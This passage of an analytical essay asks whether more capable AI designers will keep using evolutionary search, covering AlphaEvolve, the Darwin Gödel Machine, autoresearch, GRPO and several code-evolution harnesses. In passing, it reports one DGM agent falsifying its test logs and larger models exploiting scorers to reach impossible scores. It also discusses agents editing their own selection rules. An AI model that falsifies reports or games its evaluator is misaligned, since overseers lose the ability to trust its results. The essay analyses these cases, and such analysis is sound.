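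Agents that had evolved on these two tasks were much better than the original agent at producing agents to grade mathematics solutions, a task they had never worked on. They had added general tools, such as persistent memory and performance tracking. Agents evolved with the hand-adapted DGM showed little or no such benefit.

The comparisons again used equal numbers of rounds, which doesn't guarantee that the methods used equal resources. Other successors focus on coding. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure based on all of an agent's descendants. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) presents another successor.

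### How to recognize an open-ended system

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls hyperagents "fully open-ended systems", but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues note that their tasks, evaluators and language models were fixed, and that their results do not yet show unlimited or accelerating improvement.

A good test of open-endedness would fix the observer and the error measure before the run. One predictor could study the first tenth of the system's products and another the first half, and both could then try to predict the rest. If the products get steadily harder for the first predictor to predict, and the second does better on all of them, the system has been novel and learnable over that period. A random walk would also pass, so the products need to achieve something too. For example, later products could solve problems that neither earlier ones nor direct training with the same computing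 budget can solve.

POET and the DGM are also limited by what their designers fixed. POET can only generate terrains that its settings can describe. The DGM is less restricted because its agents are written in Python, which can express any computation, but its language model, its rules for choosing parents and its benchmark stay the same. Those rules exclude agents with a perfect score, so the search would have no parents left if every agent in the archive solved every task.

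Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest evolving the tasks along with the agents, as POET does. Letting agents rewrite their own evaluator would remove another limit but would be risky, since one DGM agent has already falsified its test logs. A finite run can only show that a system has not levelled off yet, however much freedom the system has. Hughes and colleagues therefore attach a time horizon to the claim that a system is open-ended, which for AdA was about one month.

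## How much of current AI development is evolutionary

The argument's first premise is that today's most capable designers use variation and selection to build AI. Testing this premise requires evidence that leading developers ran evolutionary searches on systems they later trained or deployed. Google has published the clearest examples.

### AlphaEvolve at Google

Google opened AlphaEvolve, its code evolution system, to a limited group of cloud customers in December 2025 and to all cloud customers on 9 July 2026. The table lists results from *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025), a May 2026 account by Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve team, and *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026). Every figure comes from Google or the customer concerned.

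| Where | Reported result | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide | Google |
| A kernel used in Gemini | 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% | Google |
| Spanner, a Google database | 20% less writing to storage per request | Google |
| Klarna, training a financial model | Twice the training speed | Customer |
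| FM Logistic, warehouse routes | 10.4% better routing | Customer |
| Kinaxis, forecasting | Over 22% better accuracy, over 90% less running time on benchmarks | Customer |

A *kernel* is a small program that does one calculation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices. Making this kernel 23% faster cut Gemini's total training time by about 1%, which implies that the kernel took up only about 4% to 5% of that time. A 100-day training run would finish one day earlier, which is worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but the other 99 days don't depend on AlphaEvolve.

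The Spanner database writes more to disk than its users ask it to store, because it keeps reorganizing its files. The Spanner result cuts this writing by a fifth. If storing 1 gigabyte used to cause 10 gigabytes of writing, it would now cause 8.

The AlphaEvolve team also reports that one of the system's circuit designs went into the next generation of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and that chip designers now use the system regularly. In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for what to discard when a cache (a small, fast memory) is full, a task that had previously taken people months. The team calls AlphaEvolve a "core component" of Google's infrastructure.

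This meets the standard set for premise 1 because AlphaEvolve clearly uses evolutionary search and Google put its results into the systems that train Gemini.

The customers' figures are weaker evidence. Google chose which customers to feature, and none of them reports a failure. Klarna's engineers say the system tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks and found rewrites that no engineer would have attempted, but nobody tested what an engineer with an ordinary coding assistant could do in the same time. The advertising company WPP comes closest to a comparison, reporting gains of about 1% from manual work and 5% to 10% from AlphaEvolve, but the manual work came first and the two efforts may have differed in cost.

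Customers still supply the starting program and the evaluator, and at the software company JetBrains, "engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision".

### Evidence from outside Google

*Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2025) provides a check from outside the company. The Berkeley researchers applied code evolution to 11 problems in computer systems, mostly with the open-source harness OpenEvolve. Several of the problems concern the infrastructure that AI runs on.

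One task was to run a job cheaply on "spot instances", spare cloud computers that cost 60% to 90% less than ordinary ones but can disappear at any moment. The best published policy used any available spot instance whenever the job fell behind schedule. That wastes time when instances keep disappearing, because each switch takes setup time. The evolved policy tracks how stable the supply has been and waits if the supply looks unreliable and the deadline allows. It saved 7% more on average than the published policy and met every deadline.

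The search found this policy in round 389 of 400. Its programs were tracking recent availability by round 90 and adjusting their safety margins by round 180, and they added selective waiting last. Inheritance should help with this kind of problem because each addition built on the earlier ones.

Evolutionary search improved on the published or baseline solution in most of the 11 tasks. In one task it only matched the best known cost, and in another, compressing a model's weights, the evolved program made the model's predictions 14.2% worse at a similar size. Each search cost no more than about $20 and took at most half a day, not counting the hours or days researchers spent preparing the problem and the evaluator.

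Headline results from this kind of work should be read with some care. The text of *Barbarians at the Gate* reports a fivefold speed-up over a frontier laboratory's private version for the program that spreads a model's load across GPUs, but its summary table gives a twofold one. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a follow-up by the same group, reports a factor of 13. It also gives averages over three runs, which are worse than the best run. With GPT-5 writing the programs, OpenEvolve's average beat the human-designed reference on six of ten tasks, tied on one and lost on three.

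These results show that the tools are useful, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from evolution. Oved and colleagues later compared evolution with repeated sampling on three of these tasks, and with GPT-5 mini the two methods performed nearly the same at equal cost.

Cheng and colleagues also explain why systems work suits these methods. Running a scheduler on recorded workloads measures how fast it is, and a simple check shows whether it has assigned every job. The code is usually short, and testing it in a simulator takes little compute. Kernels also have these properties, but full training runs don't.

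### The main training pipeline

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes in detail how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a pair of large language models. The process had four stages.

1. Pre-train each model on 32 to 33 trillion tokens, using a refined form of gradient descent called Muon.
2. For each field, such as mathematics or coding, train a separate specialist on examples of good answers.
3. Improve each specialist by reinforcement learning with GRPO.
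4. Train a single model to imitate all the specialists.

The specialists don't compete with each other the way members of an evolving population do. Each covers its own field, and the final model learns from all of them, so a specialist in mathematics never replaces one in coding.

The company's September 2026 model went through the same kind of process, starting with 45 trillion tokens. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the later stages involved "no algorithmic innovation" and improved the model through automatically generating more and better training tasks. Neither account includes evolution strategies or population-based training among the stages.

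AlphaEvolve can try thousands of kernels because testing each one is quick, but a developer can't afford to repeat a 45-trillion-token training run many times.

Developers may have used a method even if their published documents don't mention it. A technical report describes the final run, and it often lists a learning rate without the dozens of small experiments that led to it. System cards, the documents that companies publish with closed models, focus on capabilities and safety tests and include little about training. Even a complete list of Gemini's training stages would not show whether training used the old kernel or the evolved one.

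Suppose that, before reading a report, we think there is a 50% chance that the developer used evolutionary search somewhere, and that a developer who had used it would mention it only 20% of the time. After reading a report that doesn't mention it, the chance is still

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44%.

A company that had trained its models' weights by evolution strategies would have no reason to describe a gradient optimizer in detail, so it is reasonable to conclude that gradient descent trained these models. The lack of any mention of evolutionary search is much weaker evidence that nobody used it to choose a setting or speed up a piece of code.

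### Coding agents that edit training code

Some of that unreported work may now look like *autoresearch*, a small project that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released in March 2026. According to *karpathy/autoresearch*, a coding agent edits the program that trains a small language model, runs it for exactly five minutes and measures how well the model predicts unseen text. The agent keeps the edit if the result improved, discards it otherwise, and starts again. It may change almost anything about the model and its training, but not the code that measures the result.

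This is hill climbing, the smallest kind of evolutionary search, with well-informed variation. In an early run shown on the website Garry's List, the agent kept 15 of 83 experiments. In a later run, it carried out 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, according to Fortune (2026). Together, these improvements made training a somewhat larger model 11% faster.

That transfer matters because the five-minute limit can favour changes that only help short runs. One of the first edits the agent kept in the early run halved the amount of text the model processed before each update, which fitted more updates into the five minutes. An edit like this might be useless or harmful in a run of several weeks. The 11% is good evidence that the changes as a whole didn't only help short runs, although the larger model was still small by industry standards. The result doesn't show whether 700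 separate edits to the original program would have included the same 20 improvements.

Evolutionary loops are hard to count because almost any use of a coding agent resembles one. Cheng and colleagues group ordinary assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor with AlphaEvolve because they can also write, test and revise code. But fixing a bug from an error message is closer to instruction than to selection, whereas Karpathy's loop uses a measured score to decide which version to keep. Laboratories publish far more about how much code their agents write than about how many of those agents use this kind of selection.

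### Reinforcement learning as selection

Reinforcement learning is the hardest case because it is a standard part of the main pipeline and looks like selection. GRPO has the model write several answers to one question and scores each answer. It then subtracts the group's average score, divides by the standard deviation of the scores, and changes the weights to make above-average answers more likely. If one of four answers is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the right answer gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

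Biologists use the *replicator equation* to describe how selection changes a population made up of several types. If a type has share *x* and score *f*, and *m* is the average score of the whole population, then

rate of change of *x* = *x* × (*f* − *m*).

A type's share grows if it scores above the average and shrinks if it scores below it. For example, the types could be three possible answers, A, B and C, and their shares the probabilities that a model gives them, here 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Only B is correct, so if a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.3.

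| Answer | Share | Score | Score minus average | Rate, replicator equation | Rate, ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.15 | −0.063 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | +0.7 | +0.21 | +0.070 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.06 | −0.007 |

One full step at the replicator rates changes the shares to 0.35, 0.51 and 0.14. The rates add up to zero, as they must. A remains exactly 2.5 times as common as C because they have the same score.

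The last column shows what the usual form of reinforcement learning would do. A model normally stores a number for each option and converts these numbers into probabilities with the softmax formula. The ordinary gradient changes each stored number by *x* × (*f* − *m*), and softmax then brings in the share *x* a second time. The *natural* gradient removes this extra *x* because it measures step size by how much the probabilities change. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows mathematically that the natural gradient gives exactly the replicator equation, while the ordinary gradient gives a "warped" version of it.

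The difference matters most when good answers are rare. Suppose the correct answer has a 1% share and a single wrong answer has the other 99%. With the same step size, the replicator equation raises the correct answer's share about 50 times as fast as the ordinary gradient. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) changed one line of a standard algorithm to skip the extra factor. In three card games, two of them simple forms of poker, the modified version improved faster than the original and came closer to unbeatable play.

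#### The case for calling it selection

The equation has a mathematical connection to reinforcement learning. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) refers to a known equivalence in which one learner's probabilities can stand for the shares of types in a population. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) derives the replicator form for PPO, another common algorithm, in the limit of very small steps.

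Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, made a prediction from the same idea. They treated the ways a model might solve a problem as competing types under GRPO, and supposed that the evaluator makes mistakes. The outcome then depends on

*J* = (share of right answers that pass) − (share of wrong answers that pass).

If a test passes 90% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones, *J* is 0.6, and the wrong types should die out, though more slowly than with a perfect test. If it passes 40% of correct programs and 50% of wrong ones, *J* is −0.1, and the wrong types should take over. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks, deliberately adding errors to the scoring, and its accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when *J* was negative. Thinking of training as selection is therefore useful, at least for predicting whether training with an imperfect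 test will improve a model.

#### The case against

The replicator equation describes selection but not how new types arise, which is half the purpose of evolutionary search. If a type's share is zero, its rate of change is also zero, so it never appears. Rad and colleagues accept this and conclude that such training can strengthen ways of reasoning the model already has but can't reliably add new ones. That conclusion may be too strong for real language models, because they give nearly every text some tiny probability, and rewarding one answer also changes the probabilities of many related ones.

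The same equation also describes processes that people don't usually call evolutionary. *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) points out that it corresponds formally to Bayes' rule. Suppose a doctor gives three diseases probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and then sees a test result that is twice as likely under the second disease as under the others. The probabilities become 0.38, 0.46 and 0.15. The second disease gains because its score, here the likelihood of the test result, is above average.

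Inheritance is the more serious difficulty. In code evolution, a child program contains most of its parent's text, whereas in reinforcement learning the model writes each answer from the question alone. Training discards the answers after using them to update the weights. Answers in the next round tend to resemble the rewarded ones, which might satisfy Godfrey-Smith's loose test of heredity, but no answer has a parent. The model does have a parent, the version before the last update, but it doesn't compete with other models, so there is no selection among them.

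In reinforcement learning, selection acts on answers and inheritance passes between models, whereas evolutionary search applies both to the same set of candidates. Evolution strategies raised a similar problem, because their next step also depends on the scores of discarded trials. It seems fair to describe reinforcement learning as a form of selection, but misleading to count it as evolutionary search.

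### Premise 1 under two definitions

Premise 1 is clearly true if "evolutionary" is defined widely, as any process where the scores of trials shape later trials. This definition includes reinforcement learning, as well as trying three learning rates and keeping the best. Most of what developers do after pre-training would count, and it is hard to imagine a developer who does none of it.

Under the narrower definition used here, in which candidates with good scores become the parents of new ones, at least one leading developer uses evolutionary search. Google runs such searches routinely and has used the results in its chips, its data centres and the training of Gemini. There is little public evidence that the other leading laboratories do the same. Liquid AI used evolutionary search to find architectures, but it is a much smaller company, and Nvidia's automated search wasn't evolutionary.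 The measured effect on training is also modest. Gemini's training depends on gradient descent, and AlphaEvolve's kernel shortens it by about 1%.

The argument needs the same definition in every premise. Someone who cites the success of reinforcement learning to make premise 1 impressive can't then support premise 2 with comparisons between AlphaEvolve-style systems and repeated sampling. If every premise uses the wide definition, the conclusion is only that very capable designers would keep learning from trials they have scored, which few people would dispute.

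## Do more capable designers need evolutionary search less?

Premise 2 is that designers use evolutionary search because, on some problems, it gets results that direct design can't match at the same cost. At equal cost, evolution clearly beat independent sampling on a few problems and barely beat it on others. There is much less evidence about how it compares with a competent designer working directly, and most of that evidence comes from company reports. On the Ramsey number R(4, 20), a mathematician using a well-chosen random search did far better than AlphaEvolve. The premise is probably true of some problems, but nobody has measured how many.

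Premise 3 holds that the same reason would apply to far more capable designers. Whether it would depends on what the reason is.

### Four reasons to search

Designers often use search because they have no usable gradient. For example, there is no midpoint between two software libraries, so a gradient can't guide the choice between them. A more capable designer can sometimes make such a choice differentiable, as DARTS did for network architectures. Where that fails, there are still alternatives to evolutionary search, such as the solver that Nvidia used to assemble Nemotron-51B.

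Predicting the effect of a change can also take far longer than measuring it. A GPU kernel may run in milliseconds, but predicting its exact running time means working through what every part of the chip will do. A better engineer could rule out most bad kernels without running them, but she would still have to time the last few.

Fast, reliable tests remain useful however capable the designer is, because running a one-second test is quicker than reasoning about the same question for an hour. But independent sampling also benefits from fast tests, so their usefulness alone doesn't favor evolutionary search. The tests may also become less reliable as models improve, because better models are better at finding ways to exploit the scorer.

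Finally, when a score is misleading, as in the robot maze, there is reason to keep unusual candidates that score badly. More capable designers should more often be able to write a better score instead, although they will presumably also take on problems where nobody yet knows which steps lead to a solution.

Greater capability therefore weakens three of these reasons, and the remaining one doesn't require inheritance. Inheritance helps when a solution is too long to get right in one attempt. If a solution needs *k* steps and an attempt gets any given step right with probability *p*, finding it takes an average of (1/*p*)^*k* independent samples, or *k*/*p* proposals from a search that keeps each successful step. The table starts with the two-step example from the cost comparison and again assumes that a proposal costs six times as much as a sample.

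| Chance of getting a step right | Steps needed | Independent samples | Evolved proposals | Cost of proposals, in samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 2 | 2,500 | 100 | 600 |
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| 1 in 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 120 |
| 9 in 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 11.1 | 67 |

On a two-step problem, a designer whose success rate on each step improves from 1 in 50 to 1 in 2 should stop using evolution. If she then moves to a ten-step problem, evolution is again the better choice, more than eight times as efficient as sampling. This is a crude model, because a real proposal can make several steps at once and an evaluator can't always recognize a half-finished solution. But it explains how two people who agree about how search works can disagree about its future, if one is thinking of a fixed set of problems and the other of the hardest problems that designers can attempt at the time.

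### The case that the need persists

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern argues that many successful systems work on two levels. A fast inner process does most of the optimization but uses a proxy for the real goal, and a slow outer process checks the results against the goal itself. For example, a company can plan its deliveries with algorithms and judge its progress by daily users, but it will eventually go bankrupt if it never makes a profit.

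A bankruptcy gives very little information because it is a single yes-or-no outcome of millions of decisions and doesn't show which of them were bad. Gwern compares several ways of learning from such outcomes. Evolution doesn't identify which decisions mattered. A basic reinforcement learning method encourages every action in the games it won and discourages every action in those it lost. If it plays 100 games of Pong with 200 decisions each and wins 12, it encourages 2,400 decisions and discourages 17,600, including many good ones. PILCO, which learns a model of its surroundings and plans with it, can trace the effect of each decision. It balanced a simulated pole after as few as 10 attempts, while standard methods can struggle to do so in 10,000. But PILCO needs so much computation that it can't handle problems much more complex than that.

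Gwern accepts that reliance on the outer check "can and should be reduced" as planning improves, but not to zero while the inner process optimizes for anything other than the real goal. Without selection by match results, for example, the agents that learned to play Capture the Flag might have learned to collect points even when doing so lost them the match.

The essay supports a weaker claim than premise 3. Companies vary, and bankruptcy selects among them, but Gwern stresses that they can't copy themselves, so a successful company leaves no line of improved descendants. A designer who followed Gwern's advice would always test her designs against the real goal, but she could produce them in any way. Gwern also makes an exception for good enough planners. An AI that could foresee all the damage its movements might do would perhaps not need pain, which is another of the essay's outer checks.

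In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) gives the falling cost of computation as a different reason to expect more search. Researchers built human knowledge into programs for chess, Go, speech and vision, but general methods that used more computation later outperformed those programs. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

Sutton's "search" covers much more than evolution, however. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 searched through possible moves and didn't breed new programs from old ones. Independent sampling also gets better results from more computation. Sutton's lesson even counts against a harness like AlphaEvolve's, because people designed its islands, archive and prompt rules. Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman AI must be open-ended, but their definition of open-endedness doesn't require evolution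 either.

### The case that it fades

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calculates how slow natural selection is in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*. Suppose carriers of a mutation have 1 + *s* times as many children as others. If the mutation spreads through a population of *N* at all, it needs about

2 ln(*N*) / *s* generations.

A mutation with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, and it has only a 6% chance of spreading at all. Yudkowsky thinks a human planner who changed her strategies at random and took 768 rounds of testing to adopt a 3% improvement would fail.

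Neither formula applies to code evolution. A harness that finds a program 3% better than the rest can build on it at the next step, as long as the evaluator detects the difference.

Yudkowsky's point about interdependent parts carries over better. If gene B gives a 5% advantage only alongside gene A, and 1% of the population has A, then B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. Natural selection has to make A common first. A programmer can design a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, which corresponds to getting many steps right in one attempt.

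In *The Wonder of Evolution*, Yudkowsky compares people who imitate evolution's way of designing to a modern bacterium imitating the biochemistry of the first self-replicating molecule. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* adds that natural selection has rarely changed how it works (sex is one of the few exceptions), whereas a sufficiently capable AI could redesign every part of how it optimizes. Such an AI would keep evolutionary search only if it found nothing better.

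These essays criticize random variation, so they don't show that selection among well-informed variants is a bad tool. Yudkowsky admires the human ability to decide "which tweaks are worth trying", but people who choose tweaks this way still test them.

The three positions lead to different predictions about what happens as designers improve.

| Position | Prediction | What would count against it |
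|---|---|---|
| Gwern | Designers rely less on selection but keep a final check against the real goal | Designers drop the check and their results don't suffer |
| Sutton | Methods that use more computation keep overtaking methods with more built-in knowledge | A hand-built method keeps its lead as budgets grow |
| Yudkowsky | Designers need fewer candidates, each with more coordinated changes | The number of candidates needed for the same result doesn't fall |

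All of these predictions could come true together. Yudkowsky's is the easiest to test with current systems.

### Fewer candidates, more work on each

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) compares two ways of using 40 million tokens to pack 26 circles. OpenEvolve prompts a language model for one change at a time, and the model can't run its program before submitting it. The paper's own harness, Vesper, gives the parent program to a coding agent, which can read files, run the program, look at the errors and try again before submitting a candidate.

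| Model | Harness | Candidates | Tokens per candidate | Best score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Vesper | 452 | 89,600 | 2.63599 | $391 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | OpenEvolve | 1,510 | 26,500 | 2.54142 | $245 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Vesper | 110 | 369,600 | 2.63586 | $42 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | OpenEvolve | 1,487 | 26,900 | 2.48092 | $27 |

OpenEvolve's score of 2.54142 matches, to five decimal places, the score of a 5 by 5 grid of equal circles with one more circle in a gap. It apparently reached that simple packing and found nothing better in the rest of its 1,510 candidates.

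Vesper's higher cost doesn't explain its lead, because with the larger model it had matched AlphaEvolve after spending about $38. Ishibashi and colleagues also gave OpenEvolve as much money as Vesper's full run cost. OpenEvolve generated 4,239 candidates and levelled off at 2.502, but judging by the price per token, this run probably used the ordinary GPT-5.2 instead of the Codex version.

The experiment covers one task with two runs per setting. The harnesses also differ, since Vesper's agents can run and debug code, its prompts are different, and it has no MAP-Elites archive. Ishibashi and colleagues attribute the result to using more tokens on each candidate, but doing so made little visible difference within Vesper. A version that let agents consult a record of earlier attempts also reached 2.63599, with 742 candidates at 54,200 tokens each.

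Vesper also kept the evolutionary loop, with five islands and a preference for high-scoring parents, as in OpenEvolve. Ishibashi and colleagues didn't test agents that all started from the original program, so we can't tell how much inheritance contributed.

The count of 452 also leaves out some of the trial and error, because an agent could run the evaluator several times before submitting a candidate. If it changes a step size and restores the old value when the score drops, it has done a round of hill climbing while producing a single candidate.

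The larger, more capable model exploited the scorer more often. When a separate agent checked for exploits, it flagged between 8% and 17% of the larger model's candidates and none of the smaller model's. Without that check, the larger model's highest raw score was over 10 billion on a task that requires fitting circles inside a square with sides of length 1. Ishibashi and colleagues discarded scores above 3 in these runs, but that cutoff would miss any exploit that scored 3 or less. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result fits Gwern's view that a stronger inner process still needs a reliable outer check.

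### Training the model during the search

AlphaEvolve's language models don't change during a run, so earlier attempts can improve only the prompt. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) also trained the model on its own attempts at the problem. Their method, TTT-Discover, repeats four steps 50 times.

1. Choose eight earlier solutions from an archive, favouring those with high scores or high-scoring offspring and giving a bonus to those the search has rarely used.
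2. Have the model write 64 attempts starting from each, 512 in total.
3. Score the attempts and update the archive.
4. Adjust the model's weights by reinforcement learning to make the best attempts more likely.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises a model's average score, but here only the best solution matters. TTT-Discover therefore gives each attempt a weight of *e*^(β × score), divides it by the average weight for attempts with the same starting point, and subtracts 1. Suppose four attempts score 1.00, 1.05, 1.05 and 1.10. If β is 100, the results are −1.00, −0.97, −0.97 and +2.95, so training reinforces only the best attempt. GRPO would give them −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, so it would neither reinforce nor discourage the two in the middle. In practice, TTT-Discover adjusts β separately for each starting point.

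The table compares methods that used the same model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and the same 25,600 attempts.

| Problem | Goal | Independent sampling | OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap constant | Lower | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 |
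| GPU kernel, microseconds | Lower | 5,390 | no figure | 1,161 |

The best human entry for that kernel took 1,371 microseconds. On a different kernel, TTT-Discover did not significantly beat the best human entry. OpenEvolve was at a disadvantage because its prompts grew so long that many of the model's responses ran out of space. The methods had equal numbers of attempts but did not cost the same, since training adds to the cost of a run. Yuksekgonul and colleagues put the total at about $500 per run. Independent sampling has neither training nor an archive, so these comparisons don't show how much training and the archive each contributed.

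Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that learning has often overtaken search on hard problems, such as Go and protein folding. But their own method, TTT-Discover, is an evolutionary search, since it picks earlier solutions by score and has the model build on them. *CURIO* (2026), which presents a later method of this kind, describes population search and training the model as complementary. The program that TTT-Discover found for the minimum overlap problem also combines gradient descent with two random search methods, hill climbing and simulated annealing.

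### Proofs from general reasoning models

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had solved or made substantial progress on ten open problems, including questions about sphere packing and Ramsey numbers. If the proofs came from a few long attempts, they would be good evidence that capable designers can do without evolutionary search.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gives some of the information needed to answer this question. It describes the ten results as "a selection", and the tokens needed to find them would cost roughly $2,000 in total at the prices of Sol, an earlier model. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated the arguments into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

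In the announcement, OpenAI didn't say how many problems it tried, a gap Willison (2026) pointed out at the time. Nor did it say how many attempts it made per problem, how it chose among them, or whether later attempts built on earlier ones. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), OpenAI says it built Astra to coordinate multiple agents on long tasks. Those agents could be improving each other's partial proofs, which would be inheritance, or dividing up the work.

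These details could change the conclusion. A model that solves 1 in 50 such problems on the first try would produce ten solutions from 500 problems, but a model that solved ten out of ten would be far more capable. The $2,000 figure doesn't distinguish between them if it covers only successful attempts. Choosing which solved problems to announce also makes a model look better than it is.

According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claims that the company's public Claude Fable model reproduced about half of the ten results within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access. That suggests a secret harness wasn't essential, but Alpöge already knew which problems a model could solve. Scientific American reports complaints from experts that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without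 properly citing them.

Fixing the problems in advance removes part of the uncertainty. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) covers all ten problems in a challenge set by mathematicians, so at least the number attempted is known. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) also fixed the budget in *FrontierMath Erdős*. They chose 68 of Erdős's open problems from a list of 652 and gave five AI systems $300 per problem to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* says that AI companies produced the most impressive earlier results but "have not disclosed much about the experiments" behind them.

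According to Epoch AI (2026), each system gets one attempt per problem, but an attempt can last 72 hours and include running code. A model could therefore write five versions of a lemma, check each one in Lean and build on the version that passes. Epoch AI publishes full transcripts of some successful attempts, so researchers could count how often models do this.

Proofs are also a difficult case for evolution. Checking a whole proof returns only pass or fail, like the evaluator that gave no partial credit for a twenty-bit string. A search can make progress only if someone, or more likely the model, divides the proof into parts that Lean can check separately. Success on proofs may therefore be weak evidence about kernels or packings, where the score reflects partial progress.

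### Where the selection goes

A capable designer could do without variation and selection altogether. This already happens when a model can produce the answer from memory. The mathematical results of 2026 may include harder cases of this, but the published details are not enough to tell.

A more capable designer could instead use fewer, better variants. FunSearch needed millions of samples, AlphaEvolve needed thousands, and Vesper needed hundreds to pack circles. These systems worked on different problems, so the numbers don't measure a trend, but they fit Yudkowsky's prediction.

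A more capable designer could move selection into training and reasoning, where it is harder to see. If she relied entirely on ordinary reinforcement learning, she would keep selection but give up evolutionary search. By contrast, a coding agent that undoes every edit that lowers the score is still hill climbing, even though no harness records it.

Premise 3 therefore looks right about selection, since tests that use few resources remain worth running however good the designer is. The premise is less certain for inheritance, which stays useful only if designers keep taking on problems too long to solve in one attempt.

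### An experiment that would decide

The existing comparisons use different models on different tasks, so they can't show whether the benefit of inheritance shrinks as models improve. A better experiment would fix ten problems, ranging from easy to almost impossible for current models, and run four models of rising capability on all of them. None of the models should have seen good solutions in training. Each run would have the same harness and the same budget in dollars, including the cost of the evaluator, and only the starting point of each attempt would vary:

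- the original program every time
- an earlier candidate chosen at random
- an earlier candidate chosen by score

Forty runs per setting would guard against the reversals that Oved and colleagues found when they compared harnesses on only a few runs. The experiment would then need 10 × 4 × 3 × 40 = 4,800 runs, costing $192,000 at $40 each. The harness should log every use of the evaluator, including those inside an agent's session. Another version of the experiment could forbid agents from testing their programs before submission, which would show how much they depend on hidden hill climbing.

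The main measurement would be the compute needed to reach a given score from the original program, divided by the compute needed to reach it from high-scoring candidates. If this ratio fell to 1 or below on every problem a model could solve, including the hardest, that would be strong evidence against premise 3. If it fell on the easy problems but stayed well above 1 on the hardest ones each model could solve, more capable designers would still benefit from evolutionary search at the limit of their abilities. If randomly chosen parents did as well as high-scoring ones, the benefit would come from building on earlier work and not from selection.

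## Selection as a tool and selection beyond the designer's control

According to the argument, far more capable designers would keep evolutionary search among their tools. This does not imply that they would have to remain open to evolution themselves. For example, a wheat breeder decides every year which plants leave seed, and after thirty years the wheat may be very different while her own aims are the same.

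### Four questions about control

A designer's control over a selection process depends on who sets the score, who makes the copies, who can stop the process, and whether the products of selection can change any of these.

| | AlphaEvolve | Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) | Plant breeder | Firms in a market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the score? | The user, who writes the evaluator | The researchers, who choose the benchmark | The breeder, along with weather and pests | Nobody in particular; it depends on what customers buy |
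| Who makes copies? | The harness | The parent agent, which edits its own code when the harness picks it | The plants, from seed the breeder sows | Managers and rivals who imitate what works |
| Who can stop it? | The user | The researchers | The breeder, unless seed escapes | No single firm; a government can in part |
| Can the products change this? | Only through a flaw in the evaluator or the software around it | They can rewrite themselves, but not the rules for choosing parents | Rarely | Yes, by advertising and lobbying |

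Designers have the most control over selection when the products play no part in their own copying. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) points out that an evolutionary algorithm has no internal notion of life, death or reproduction, since it applies these to the candidates from outside. A circle-packing program, for example, does nothing to get itself copied, whereas wheat makes its own seed, so a wheat breeder has less control than a programmer.

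Farmers have also selected for traits they never wanted. Rice growers who weed by hand pull up the barnyard grass they recognize, and over many generations some barnyard grass has come to look very much like rice. The farmers were selecting against plants that looked like weeds, but they could not control how the grass adapted.

The DGM is the closest of the four to the boundary, because its agents write their own successors. Zhang and colleagues did not let the agents change the archive or the rules for choosing parents, mainly to save computing power. They suggest letting later versions edit these rules too. Like hyperagents, another system, the Gödel Agent, can already edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*.

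More control over the process wouldn't necessarily make such agents better at evolving. *Evolutionary Connectionism* describes the same puzzle in biology, where the products of evolution clearly alter how evolution works, but it is unclear whether they systematically make later adaptation easier.

### Using selection without being subject to it

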